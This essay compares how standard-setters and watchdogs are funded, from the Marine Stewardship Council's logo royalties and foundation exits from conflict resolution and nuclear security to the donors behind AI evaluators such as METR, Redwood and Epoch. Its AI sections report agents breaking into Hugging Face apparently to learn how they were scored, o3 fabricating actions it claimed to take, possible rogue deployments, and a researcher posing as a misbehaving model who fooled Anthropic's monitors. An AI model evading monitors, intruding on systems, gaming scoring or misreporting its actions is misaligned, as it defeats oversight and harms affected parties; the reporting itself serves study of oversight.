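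Demand grew quickly after that. Greenpeace was hanging banners from buildings to shame supermarkets for the fish they sold, and retailers turned to the MSC to protect themselves from further campaigns. The same year, Walmart said it would move to buying only MSC-certified seafood. The Forum had doubted in 2002 that threats to a company's image could create enough demand on their own, and Walmart's purchasing power makes it hard to tell how much of the growth was due to Greenpeace. But the pattern resembles the one Bartley found in forestry, where protesters created a problem for retailers that a label could solve.

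In 2010/11, about fourteen years after its founding, the MSC earned more from its logo than from grants for the first time. The table combines IntraFish's figures for 2017/18 with later figures from the Charity Commission's *Financial history Marine Stewardship Council* and the MSC's reports. From 2021/22, the fee column covers all income from charitable activities, nearly all of which comes from logo licensing.

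| Year | Total income | Logo fees | Donations and grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | – | about 7% | about 75% |
| 2017/18 | £24.8 million | 73% | 24% |
| 2021/22 | £29.8 million | 88% | 8% |
| 2024/25 | £33.7 million | 94% | under 1% |
| 2025/26 | £36.9 million | 93% | 2% |

The Marine Stewardship Council had certified 624 fisheries by March 2026, according to its latest annual report, *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood*. Together they land 18.4 percent of the world's wild marine catch.

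The MSC has also become a grantmaker, putting 5 percent of its royalties into a fund that helps fisheries improve. The fund has awarded £9 million since 2019. Some of this money pays for fisheries to compare themselves with the MSC's standard and prepare for assessment. This helps poor fisheries that could not otherwise afford to apply, and 40 percent of the fund's support goes to developing economies. If a fishery later passes, the MSC will also earn royalties on its fish.

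### WWF's charge and the MSC's reply

The Forum warned in 2002 that selling the right to use a label invites charges of conflict of interest unless the seller keeps those sales carefully separate from certification. In 2016, WWF, one of the MSC's founders, made such a charge in a leaked report. It argued that the MSC could not set its standard impartially while it depended on fees from the logo, since its income rose as more fish was certified.

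The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) answers this kind of criticism by saying that it receives no money for assessments or certificates. It repeats this in its *Trustees’ Report and Consolidated Accounts for the Year Ended 31st March 2025*, which also stresses that the certifiers are independent and accredited. A subsidiary with its own board handles the licensing.

This reply answers only part of the charge, because although the MSC cannot sell a pass to a particular fishery, it writes the standard that determines how many fisheries can pass. The subsidiary is also not very separate from the MSC. In March 2026 three of its five board members, including the chairs of both boards, were also MSC trustees, and a fourth was the MSC's chief executive. The certifiers have their own conflict of interest because the fisheries pay them, and an experiment with factory auditors has shown that this arrangement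 can distort findings.

A recent dispute over the standard shows how the pressure might work. The MSC published a stricter third version, and its trustees now list among its major risks a "significant adverse reaction" from many fisheries and its dependence on a single type of charge for 90 percent of revenue. The MSC has since revised parts of the new version and given most fisheries already in the programme until November 2030 to adopt it. In 2026 its chair wrote that the revision was still under way and that the result should reflect "both robust science and the practical realities on the water".

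An organisation worried about its income would behave this way, but so might one that cared only about fish. If a standard is so strict that fisheries leave, they can keep fishing without making the improvements the MSC would have required. The MSC also aims to bring more than a third of the world's catch into its programme by 2030, which gives it a reason besides royalties to keep fisheries in.

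The MSC does, however, accept some loss of income when fisheries fall short. Some mackerel and herring fisheries have lost their certificates, and the MSC acknowledges that this took labelled products off the shelves. Another 39 fisheries were under suspension in March 2026. The MSC has a commercial reason to accept these losses, because retailers buy the label partly for protection against critics and would have little use for one that nobody believed.

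### The condition of certified stocks

In *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood* (2012), Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss found that 31 percent of the MSC-certified stocks with enough data were overfished and still being fished too heavily to recover. They called a stock overfished if it was smaller than the size that gives the largest catch year after year. Scientists at the MSC objected that even a well-managed stock will fluctuate around that size, and that fisheries managers normally call a stock overfished only when it has fallen much lower.

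In the same year, *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers*, by Nicolás Gutiérrez and colleagues, compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones. It found that 74 percent of the certified stocks and 44 percent of the uncertified ones were above the size that gives the largest sustainable catch.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found a substantial minority of certified stocks below that size, and Froese and Proelss also concluded that certified fish were much more likely than uncertified fish to come from a healthy stock. A shopper who wants to avoid depleted stocks is better off choosing labelled fish, but can't treat the label as a guarantee.

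Neither comparison shows that certification made the stocks healthier, because fisheries that are already well run can pass more easily and have more reason to apply. The MSC counts 675 improvements by fisheries in its programme over the last three years, but some might have happened anyway.

### A year's reserves and a weaker outside check

Royalties gave the MSC a secure income and let it grow to a size its donors would probably never have funded. In 2004 a few dissatisfied foundations could threaten its survival. It now collects money from sellers in many countries, and in March 2025 it held enough free reserves to cover about twelve months of spending. Losing any single brand or fishery seems unlikely to ruin it.

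It lost funders who could press for changes and had no financial interest in how many fisheries passed. Foundations had their own preferences and, as Korten recognised, could be overbearing. But the foundations that raised the alarm in 2004 had no royalties at stake, and the organisation changed its leadership soon afterwards. Donors who provide 2 percent of its income have much less power to force such a change.

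The foundations might have kept some of this influence by continuing to pay for the standard while fees covered everything else. In 2025/26 the MSC spent 22.8 percent of its budget, or about £8.3 million, on policy and maintaining the standard, which is a large sum for a donor to provide every year. Splitting the funding this way would have reduced the conflict but not removed it, because the organisation's other staff would still have depended on royalties.

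The standard-setter for a similar AI model label would have far fewer companies to charge. If five developers paid equal royalties, losing one would cost the standard-setter a fifth of its fee income, and each developer would know it had that leverage when the standard was being revised.

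## When the main funder left: conflict resolution and nuclear security

The MSC could replace its grants because supermarkets would pay to use its logo. Many fields that foundations support have nothing comparable to sell. The Hewlett Foundation stopped funding conflict resolution in 2004, and in 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would leave nuclear security. Each had been among the main donors in its field and could have afforded to stay.

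### Hewlett's twenty years in conflict resolution

Conflict resolution helps opposing sides reach an agreement through negotiation, mediation or diplomacy. The field was still young when the Hewlett Foundation began to support it in 1984. According to the foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution*, it committed $160 million over twenty years, in almost 900 grants to more than 320 organisations. It funded theory, practice and infrastructure together. With several other large foundations, it helped build 18 university centres to develop the theory, as well as leading practitioner organisations and professional associations to connect them. From 1992 it turned towards public policy disputes and conflicts abroad.

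The foundation also did some of the organising. In 2002 scholars from its theory centres met practitioners in New York to work out what new theories the field needed. The CUNY Dispute Resolution Consortium's *DRC Hewlett Theory Center Conference Proceedings* recounts that the other organisers urged the foundation to be more involved than funders usually are. Its programme officer, Melanie Greenberg, then became a main organiser of the discussion on international disputes. So when Hewlett left two years later, the field lost an organiser as well as a funder.

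The Hewlett Foundation had ample money at the end of 2004, with assets of more than $6.3 billion. Its grants that year came to $169 million, more than conflict resolution had received in two decades. That October, its board set up a new programme in global development.

Some of the last grants were meant to ease the Hewlett Foundation's exit. The foundation's *Mediation Center for Dispute Resolution* lists a $150,000 grant, awarded in April 2004 and running well into 2005, for work on a shared body of negotiation theory. According to its *National Conference on Peacemaking Conflict Resolution*, in July the foundation gave $19,670 to an association that held national conferences on peacemaking, for training and advice on raising money. That grant lasted twelve months, so the association was still learning to find other donors when Hewlett's funding ended.

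The Hewlett Foundation also left three guides for other grantmakers on using these methods in environmental disputes, community development and government. The guides presented mediation as a tool for causes that other donors already supported. A donor who followed them might hire a mediator to settle a dispute over a river, but would have no particular reason to pay for a theory centre or a professional association.

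### Who else would pay for mediation

Mediators had other sources of income. Two companies in a lawsuit may be willing to split a mediator's fee to avoid a trial, and a court that helps them settle has one fewer case to hear. Courts were employing people for this work well before Hewlett left. Stephanie Smith, a consultant to the Hewlett programme from 1997, had spent the previous five years directing alternatives to trial at the federal district court in northern California (Stanford Law School, *Stephanie Smith*). In 1998 Congress passed the Alternative Dispute Resolution Act, which required every federal district court to run a programme of alternatives to trial.

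Universities could keep some of the theorists. George Mason University's institute, one of the theory centres at the 2002 meeting, later became a school. Avruch (2013), in *Does Our Field Have a Centre?*, reflects on how its teaching changed as the field grew. The institute began with graduate degrees and later added an undergraduate one, so it could draw on students' fees as well as grants. A centre at Stanford has also outlived Hewlett's programme. Stanford Law School's *Researcher / Practitioner Collaboration* lists Hewlett among the centre's past sources of core funding, alongside the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress created.

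The two centres at well-known universities suggest why a centre that taught degree students was safer than one that only held conferences and published research, though they can't show how the other sixteen fared. The associations were in the weakest position because, although their members could pay dues, no court or university depended on the associations for its own work.

### MacArthur's bet on nuclear security

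MacArthur, which had helped start the FSC, set up a programme on international peace and security in 1984. Its nuclear grantees studied how to prevent the use and spread of nuclear weapons, trained specialists and kept unofficial talks going between hostile countries. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's support for nuclear security at $460 million over three decades.

In 2015 the foundation made nuclear security one of its four "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited programmes. It wanted a more stable system of nuclear treaties and controls by 2025. By 2030 it wanted broad commitment among governments to an agreement to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb, and to eliminate the stockpiles.

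The MacArthur Foundation hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to judge whether 228 grants worth $100.8 million had brought these goals closer. In its summary, the foundation credited grantees with a "deep reservoir of credible solutions" and with keeping countries in contact when relations were poor. But the system of treaties and controls was considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015, partly because of weaker American leadership. The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" to the longer-term goals in the time available.

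These findings support changing the goal more than leaving the field. According to the same summary, the evaluators did not assess the wider field or the grantees' work in general, and any broader use of the findings would be a misuse. The summary also lists opportunities for further work. In February 2024, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*) that people had been trying to end production of these materials since the 1960s, and that it could be unrealistic to expect this within five to ten years.

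MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, gave a different defence, saying that a foundation that never ended programmes could not "change with the times" or support a more diverse set of grantees. That is a reasonable argument for leaving a field, but it would apply equally to a programme that was meeting its targets.

MacArthur told grantees of its decision by email in February 2021. They knew the Big Bet was temporary, but the foundation had supported their field since long before the bet began. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, said he had not expected the decision and, as far as he knew, no one else in the field had either.

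### The final grants

The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million more before it left. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of this. Half, $12.8 million, went to ten "anchor" organisations as flexible support they could spend on salaries or looking for new donors. Another $5.5 million was for bringing new people and organisations into the field. The rest paid for research that challenged the theory of nuclear deterrence and for work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

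The evaluators, again from ORS Impact, rated the support for anchor organisations the most successful part. Nearly half of the ten had found some replacement money, though even a small grant would count, and most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before. The interviews ended in July 2024, too early to show how grantees managed without MacArthur.

MacArthur was paying to recruit people into the field while withdrawing much of the money that might have employed them. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

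Some grantees used the transition well. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, write that one organisation used its award to obtain matching money from an individual donor. Another proposed using its last grant to endow a permanent policy fellowship. Few grantees could create a useful endowment this way. The average anchor grant was $1.28 million. An organisation that invested all of it and spent 4 percent a year would have about $51,000 annually, perhaps enough for one junior fellow.

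### The nuclear field without MacArthur

In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, nearly a third of it ($15 million) from MacArthur. A newer donor, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give about $10 million a year, so she expected a gap of only $5 million after 2023. Even so, she predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

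The two forecasts can both be right only if the new money was a poor substitute for the old. Toma thought MacArthur's large, flexible, multi-year grants let organisations attract staff and take risks in a way that small, restricted ones did not. She ran a network of peace and security funders and was urging donors to give more, so she had reason to stress the danger. The evaluators' interviews show that some people left, but they don't show a mass departure.

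Tierney's organisation is a useful case because its figures are public. In an urgent appeal to supporters in July 2021, Tierney wrote that it would lose $335,000 a year from MacArthur, its largest grant, out of a budget of about $1.2 million. By early 2024 he was telling Inside Philanthropy that the organisation was "very stable" and would adjust. He had reason to sound alarmed when asking for donations and confident when speaking to the philanthropic press, so the truth may lie between the two accounts. But the organisation survived the loss of 28 percent of its income, with help from other foundations and individual donors.

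Others found the change harder. Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called it disruptive, though she was grateful for three years' notice. N Square, a network that tries to attract creative people to the field, described constrained funding and an organisation at "a crossroads" in its 2023 report, *After Eight*.

Donors have since begun to pool their efforts. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) announced grants to 20 organisations. Eight of the grants, worth about $3 million, came through a consortium formed in 2025 with Longview and other donors. Carnegie now calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, but the roughly $180 million it has given since 1983 is well under half of MacArthur's total. Most of the consortium's grants pay for defined projects, such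 as a war game about limited nuclear strikes or a model of the effects of nuclear war. These grants support researchers' work on the projects, but their employers have to find the money for everything else.

### Coefficient Giving closes its Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving, a main funder of AI safety, recently ended a smaller programme, the Forecasting Fund, which supported people and tools that estimate the odds of future events and then check the estimates against what happens. Its *Request for Proposals* offered about $8 million to $10 million for AI that could improve forecasting and reasoning, with applications due by February 6, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund. It would still review the proposals, but expected to pay for fewer projects than planned.

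Neither this notice nor the fund's own page gives a reason. According to Coefficient Giving, the fund became inactive on March 30, but "key forecasting grants" continue through other programmes, including one on advanced AI. Forecasters have therefore lost a dedicated budget but may keep the donor if their work serves its other aims. Applicants had less than three weeks between the deadline and the announcement, whereas MacArthur's grantees had about three years.

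A fund can also close when a field needs it less. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the Long-Term Future Fund was one of few donors in AI safety when it began in 2017, but that several large grant programmes have since appeared. Its grantees can at least apply elsewhere.

### What grantees could have seen coming

Before 2021, nuclear organisations could have measured how much they depended on MacArthur. Toma mapped grants made between 2014 and 2020 and found a cluster of organisations with few major funders besides MacArthur. Any grantee could measure its own dependence from its accounts. So could an AI evaluator, whose field also gets much of its money from a few donors.

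A donor's share of income can understate the danger, however. Paul Brest, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, explained why in an essay of about 2002. Donors who pay for projects often refuse to cover their share of rent, accounting and management, or cap it at around 10 percent, so someone else has to fill the gap:

gap = direct cost of projects × (real overhead rate − overhead rate donors pay)

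Suppose an institute runs projects with direct costs of $800,000 and has an overhead rate of 25 percent. If project donors pay only 10 percent for overhead, the institute is $120,000 short. A general grant of that size is only 12 percent of its $1 million budget, but without it the institute loses money on every project. Almost half of Hewlett's grant money in those years was general support, compared with 11 percent at large foundations overall. Grantees that used general support to cover overhead would have found Hewlett's money especially hard to replace.

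The lack of paying clients was just as visible. Everyone benefits if an analyst helps prevent a nuclear war, so nobody in particular has a reason to pay her. The governments that control the weapons have ample money, but she may need to criticise them. Toma compared the $42 million a year she expected from private donors with $63.4 billion in American government spending on nuclear forces, and argued that philanthropists had to fund a check on governments.

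University posts gave some nuclear specialists protection that independent institutes lacked. MacArthur's final grantees included centres at Harvard and Stanford, whose senior scholars could hold jobs that did not depend on a single grant.

Two departures from the foundation were also signs that it might leave the field. The president who had launched the Big Bets left in 2019, and Emma Belcher, the programme's longtime head, moved to another funder, the Ploughshares Fund, in 2020. The review that ended the programme followed late that year. Hewlett had already left nuclear funding too. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) describes a temporary effort that began in 2008 with no stated exit date and made its last grants in 2014.

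John Olin told his trustees decades in advance that they must close his foundation. MacArthur ended its nuclear programme earlier than it had planned. Its staff later advised other funders to make a concrete exit plan from the start and to be unambiguous with grantees.

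## How donors built today's AI evaluators

While MacArthur's nuclear grantees were looking for new donors, groups that test AI were attracting more money. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $22.7 million to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. The grant exceeded everything Coefficient had given the group from 2022 to 2025, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Funders*. But the field is still small, and its private evaluators often focus on particular risks, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

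Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. When it invited proposals on testing what models can do, it warned that such tests were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It asked for harder tests, research on methods and better access for outside evaluators. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter, quotes a 2026 job advertisement in which Coefficient described a shift to "strategy-driven creation of new grantees". Warren Weaver worked in a similar way, but his grantees already had university posts, while an organisation that a donor creates may have no other support.

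### METR

METR began as a team led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recommended $265,000 for the center in March 2022. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records another $1.25 million over two years. The center also did theoretical research, so the evaluators probably received only part of this money.

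METR's first large gift came in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of it was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR now also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters. The list is incomplete and does not include Coefficient. With so many donors, METR looks less vulnerable to losing one than the nuclear groups that relied on MacArthur, but a single donor could still be giving most of the money.

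METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. In an earlier appeal for donations, it was open to gifts from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier developer. The rule covers only money, and in 2026 critics objected to personal ties between METR and the companies.

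METR accepts free use of AI companies' models for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Donors could replace part of this by paying for METR's use of public models, but they can't buy access to models that developers haven't released.

That access has grown. METR once described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements for access. By 2026 it had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

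For the same project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately had they also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they could for a model that reasons in writing. An evaluator without company funding therefore published an unwelcome finding about a company that had given it access, but one case can't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major product launch.

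### Redwood Research and Epoch AI

Redwood Research studies how developers can safely use AI systems that might be working against them. Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and others founded it in 2021 as a research group, and it has published work with Anthropic. In 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood lists its chief scientist and two METR staff members as the investigators.

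Epoch AI, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues founded in 2022, publishes data on AI development and builds tests of what models can do. Its clients include METR, which it helped with a test of software engineering.

Coefficient has been the main donor to both groups. The table shows how much it awarded each year. Redwood's 2021 and 2022 figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant announcements, the 2023 figure from Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, and the 2025 figure from Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Epoch's figures come from its own list.

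| Year | Redwood Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.4 million | – |
| 2022 | $10.7 million | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | $5.3 million | $7.1 million |
| 2024 | – | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | $36.0 million | $8.6 million |
| 2026 | – | $26.1 million |

The empty year affected Redwood's accounts. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from Redwood's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. American charities often record all of a multi-year grant as revenue when the donor promises it, so this fall does not prove that a donor had left. But Redwood's assets also fell, from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. Coefficient's next grant was more than twelve times Redwood's 2024 spending. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic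 support". Berger is not a neutral judge, since Coefficient funds Redwood, but the accounts support his claim.

Epoch depends just as much on Coefficient for donations. Coefficient gave about 96 percent of the money from gifts of $70,000 or more whose amounts Epoch publishes. Unlike METR, Epoch also works for frontier developers under contract. It has worked on model evaluations or benchmarks for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and on a small pilot for Anthropic. Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes, and tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors do not subsidise its clients.

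One of these contracts damaged Epoch's reputation. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and then used the test to show off its model o3. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only on December 20, 2024, and some people in AI accused Epoch of impropriety, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*. Until then, readers could not take the sponsor into account, though the delay did not make the results wrong. Epoch now lists its larger contracts and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data agreements with industry.

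### Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI

Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn co-founded in May 2023, tests whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals of their own. According to Luthien, another AI safety organisation, Open Philanthropy and others funded its early work. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Donors still fund part of its research and governance.

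Apollo has reserved two seats on a future six-member board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. At the time of the change, the board had three members, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, held such a seat. The company also paid its former non-profit for intellectual property at a price assessed by an outside firm, so donors' money did not simply pass to the investors.

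The new company sells Watcher, software that monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions. Its first target customers are companies at the forefront of building or using such agents, which could include developers whose models Apollo evaluates. A harsh evaluation might annoy a customer, but it might also persuade others to buy monitoring. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes evaluations of current models as its second priority, behind research into whether future models will scheme. It gives the scientific reason that tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do.

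Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024 to build tools that use AI to examine other AI systems. It has stayed a non-profit, but in a fundraising appeal for $11 million it said it earned about 20 percent of its funding and hoped to develop this into a sustainable business, with donations paying for public-interest work that customers would not buy. Before OpenAI released o3, Transluce found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users, and published the finding. Transluce also set up the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard AEF-1 sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence for outside evaluations. Donors to earlier fields often had to pay separately for a professional standard like this.

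Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It promotes audits and develops standards for them but does not conduct any. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Its donors included Coefficient and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that may need auditors to check whether customers meet its standards.

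AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they are not executives. Brundage argued that they "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some probably do, but many are also likely to own shares in those companies. This conflict of interest is less of a risk for AVERI than for METR because AVERI never has to reach a finding on a particular company.

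### A map of who funds evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined the funding of the whole field. The researchers listed every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and safety. They then identified who had carried out each evaluation and traced the evaluator's funders, mapping 519 evaluations in all.

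Developers did 68 percent of the evaluations themselves, and others did the remaining 166 or so. The same outside organisations appeared in the reports of several developers, and developers had funded some of them. Most of the money came from a small set of donors, companies and governments. Funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, meaning that if funders and evaluators were matched at random, it would rarely be this uneven.

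Random matching is an easy standard to beat, because foundations tend to support organisations they already know. The result therefore doesn't show that the funders coordinated or influenced any findings, only that many evaluators could suffer together if a few funders changed their plans. The organisations' own lists of funders contain the same overlaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported METR and Epoch, and the investor Geoff Ralston has given to METR and AVERI.

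The map covers only ties that evaluators and funders disclose. It would omit an anonymous donor, just as Epoch's list of funders would have omitted OpenAI before December 2024. System cards are also an incomplete record of outside work. METR's study of internal models at four companies, for example, was a separate report and not part of any one model's release. The 68 percent is the share of evaluations that developers ran themselves. It counts a short automated test the same as months of investigation, so it is a poor measure of how much of the serious scrutiny they did.

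### Training people whom developers also want

Donors have given more to training than to many of the evaluators themselves. The best-known programme, MATS, gives newcomers to AI safety research a period of work under an experienced mentor. According to MATS, the mentors include Steinhardt of Transluce. MATS's *Financial Transparency* shows that cash donations rose from $6.2 million in 2024 to $20.9 million in 2025. Coefficient and Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient's founding donors, provided about 96 percent of the 2025 donations.

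OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have given MATS free use of their models, worth between $35,000 and $120,000 each time. These are small sums beside the donations, and the companies may get a good return because they can hire the graduates. The MATS accounts do not show how many graduates join evaluators and how many join developers, although the difference matters a great deal to a donor who wants to build a field of evaluators:

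cost per evaluator recruited = cost of the programme ÷ graduates who join evaluators

Suppose a programme costs $20 million and trains 200 people. If half of them join evaluators, the donor has paid $200,000 for each recruit. If only one in ten does, each recruit costs $1 million. Graduates who join a developer can't judge it from outside, but they may still make its models safer, and some may later move to an evaluator with useful knowledge of how the company works.

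In its appeal for donations, METR said it had to compete directly with developers for staff. Its evaluators assess increasingly complicated arguments about how a company trained a model and made it safe, so it needs people who could do the company's training and safety work themselves. METR called hiring its main constraint and said that fundraising limited its hiring, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". An organisation asking for money has reason to emphasise this, but AVERI's budget of about $464,000 per employee per year suggests similar pressure, though it also covers expenses other than pay.

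Higher donations help evaluators recruit. In its 2026 progress report, METR credited donors' support in hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. Transluce says it regularly competes with the top AI companies for staff and wins. Unlike geriatrics, the field has plenty of willing recruits, because many people want to work on advanced AI. But developers can raise pay as their revenue grows, while an evaluator must persuade its donors to give enough to match it.

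### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Much of the money that could pay those salaries may soon come from the same companies. In September 2026 Smith reported that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to go public later that year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that these listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10 percent a year, they would donate $37 billion, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion and compared to four or five Gates Foundations.

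Coefficient is well placed to advise these donors, and Smith called it a favourite of Anthropic executives, though Berger rejected the idea that it was "the Anthropic Foundation". So far most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger (2026) announced in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Tuna wrote in an essay for Stanford PACS that more than $200 million of this came from other donors. She also wrote that she and Moskovitz were approaching a rate of giving that would use up their fortune, so growth will increasingly have to come from others.

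Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of AI companies. In simple terms:

annual giving = share of assets given away each year × value of the assets

At 10 percent a year, Ransohoff's $37 billion would fall to $18.5 billion if the shares lost half their value. Evaluators that had hired staff based on the higher figure would all have to look for other donors at the same time. AI safety groups went through something similar in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had become an important source of grants, collapsed and the grants stopped.

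Donors with AI shares also have a conflict of interest. If an evaluator finds a serious fault in a model, the developer's share price may fall and the evaluator's donor may lose money. This can influence the evaluator even if the donor never complains, because the evaluator knows where its money comes from. Selling the shares before making grants removes the conflict, and holding a broad portfolio reduces it. Another proposal is to pool donations so that no evaluator depends on a particular donor.

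Some evaluators already have financial ties to the AI industry. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund has recommended grants to METR, which refuses gifts from Anthropic's employees. A rule that covers only employees leaves out investors, who can have far more at stake. Epoch invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most, but the shares also give it a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

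### The UK AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, a taxpayer-funded alternative to evaluators backed by private donors. It employs its own researchers to test advanced models. Its budget does not depend on a developer's share price, but ministers can cut it or change the institute's priorities. Like METR, the institute at first relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily.

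Donor-funded evaluators and government institutes also compete for the same people. Berger told Smith that government institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere had "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". He saw philanthropic organisations as a place to build up expertise that regulators could hire later. People also move the other way. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, previously led the American government's centre for AI standards.

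UK AISI also funds outside researchers. It supports METR, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. When the institute announced the first 60 grants, it put the total at £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the fund. That money pays for research, not for the institute's tests of OpenAI's models, but researchers who apply to this government-created fund may still receive money from an AI developer.

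## The 2026 dispute over METR's independence

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it relies on them for access, and some of its staff have close ties to people who work there. These ties became a political issue in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive proposed that evaluators such as METR should work inside AI companies.

### From Hugging Face to Anthropic's offices

In late July, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR set out the questions that outside investigators of such incidents should answer and the access they might need. On August 26, it published its own findings on the break-in as a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test they were taking. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that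 METR described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to make commitments about the pace of AI development that outsiders could verify. Each frontier developer would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company but come from outside it. He named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who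 work inside some banks.

Critics responded within days. On September 14, Kevin Bass (2026) called on X for a congressional investigation into what he described as a "regulatory capture machine". Two days later, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that it was not. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Leicht had predicted in an older essay, *The AI Eval Political Economy*, that evaluators' funding and personal ties would become "very effective political ammunition".

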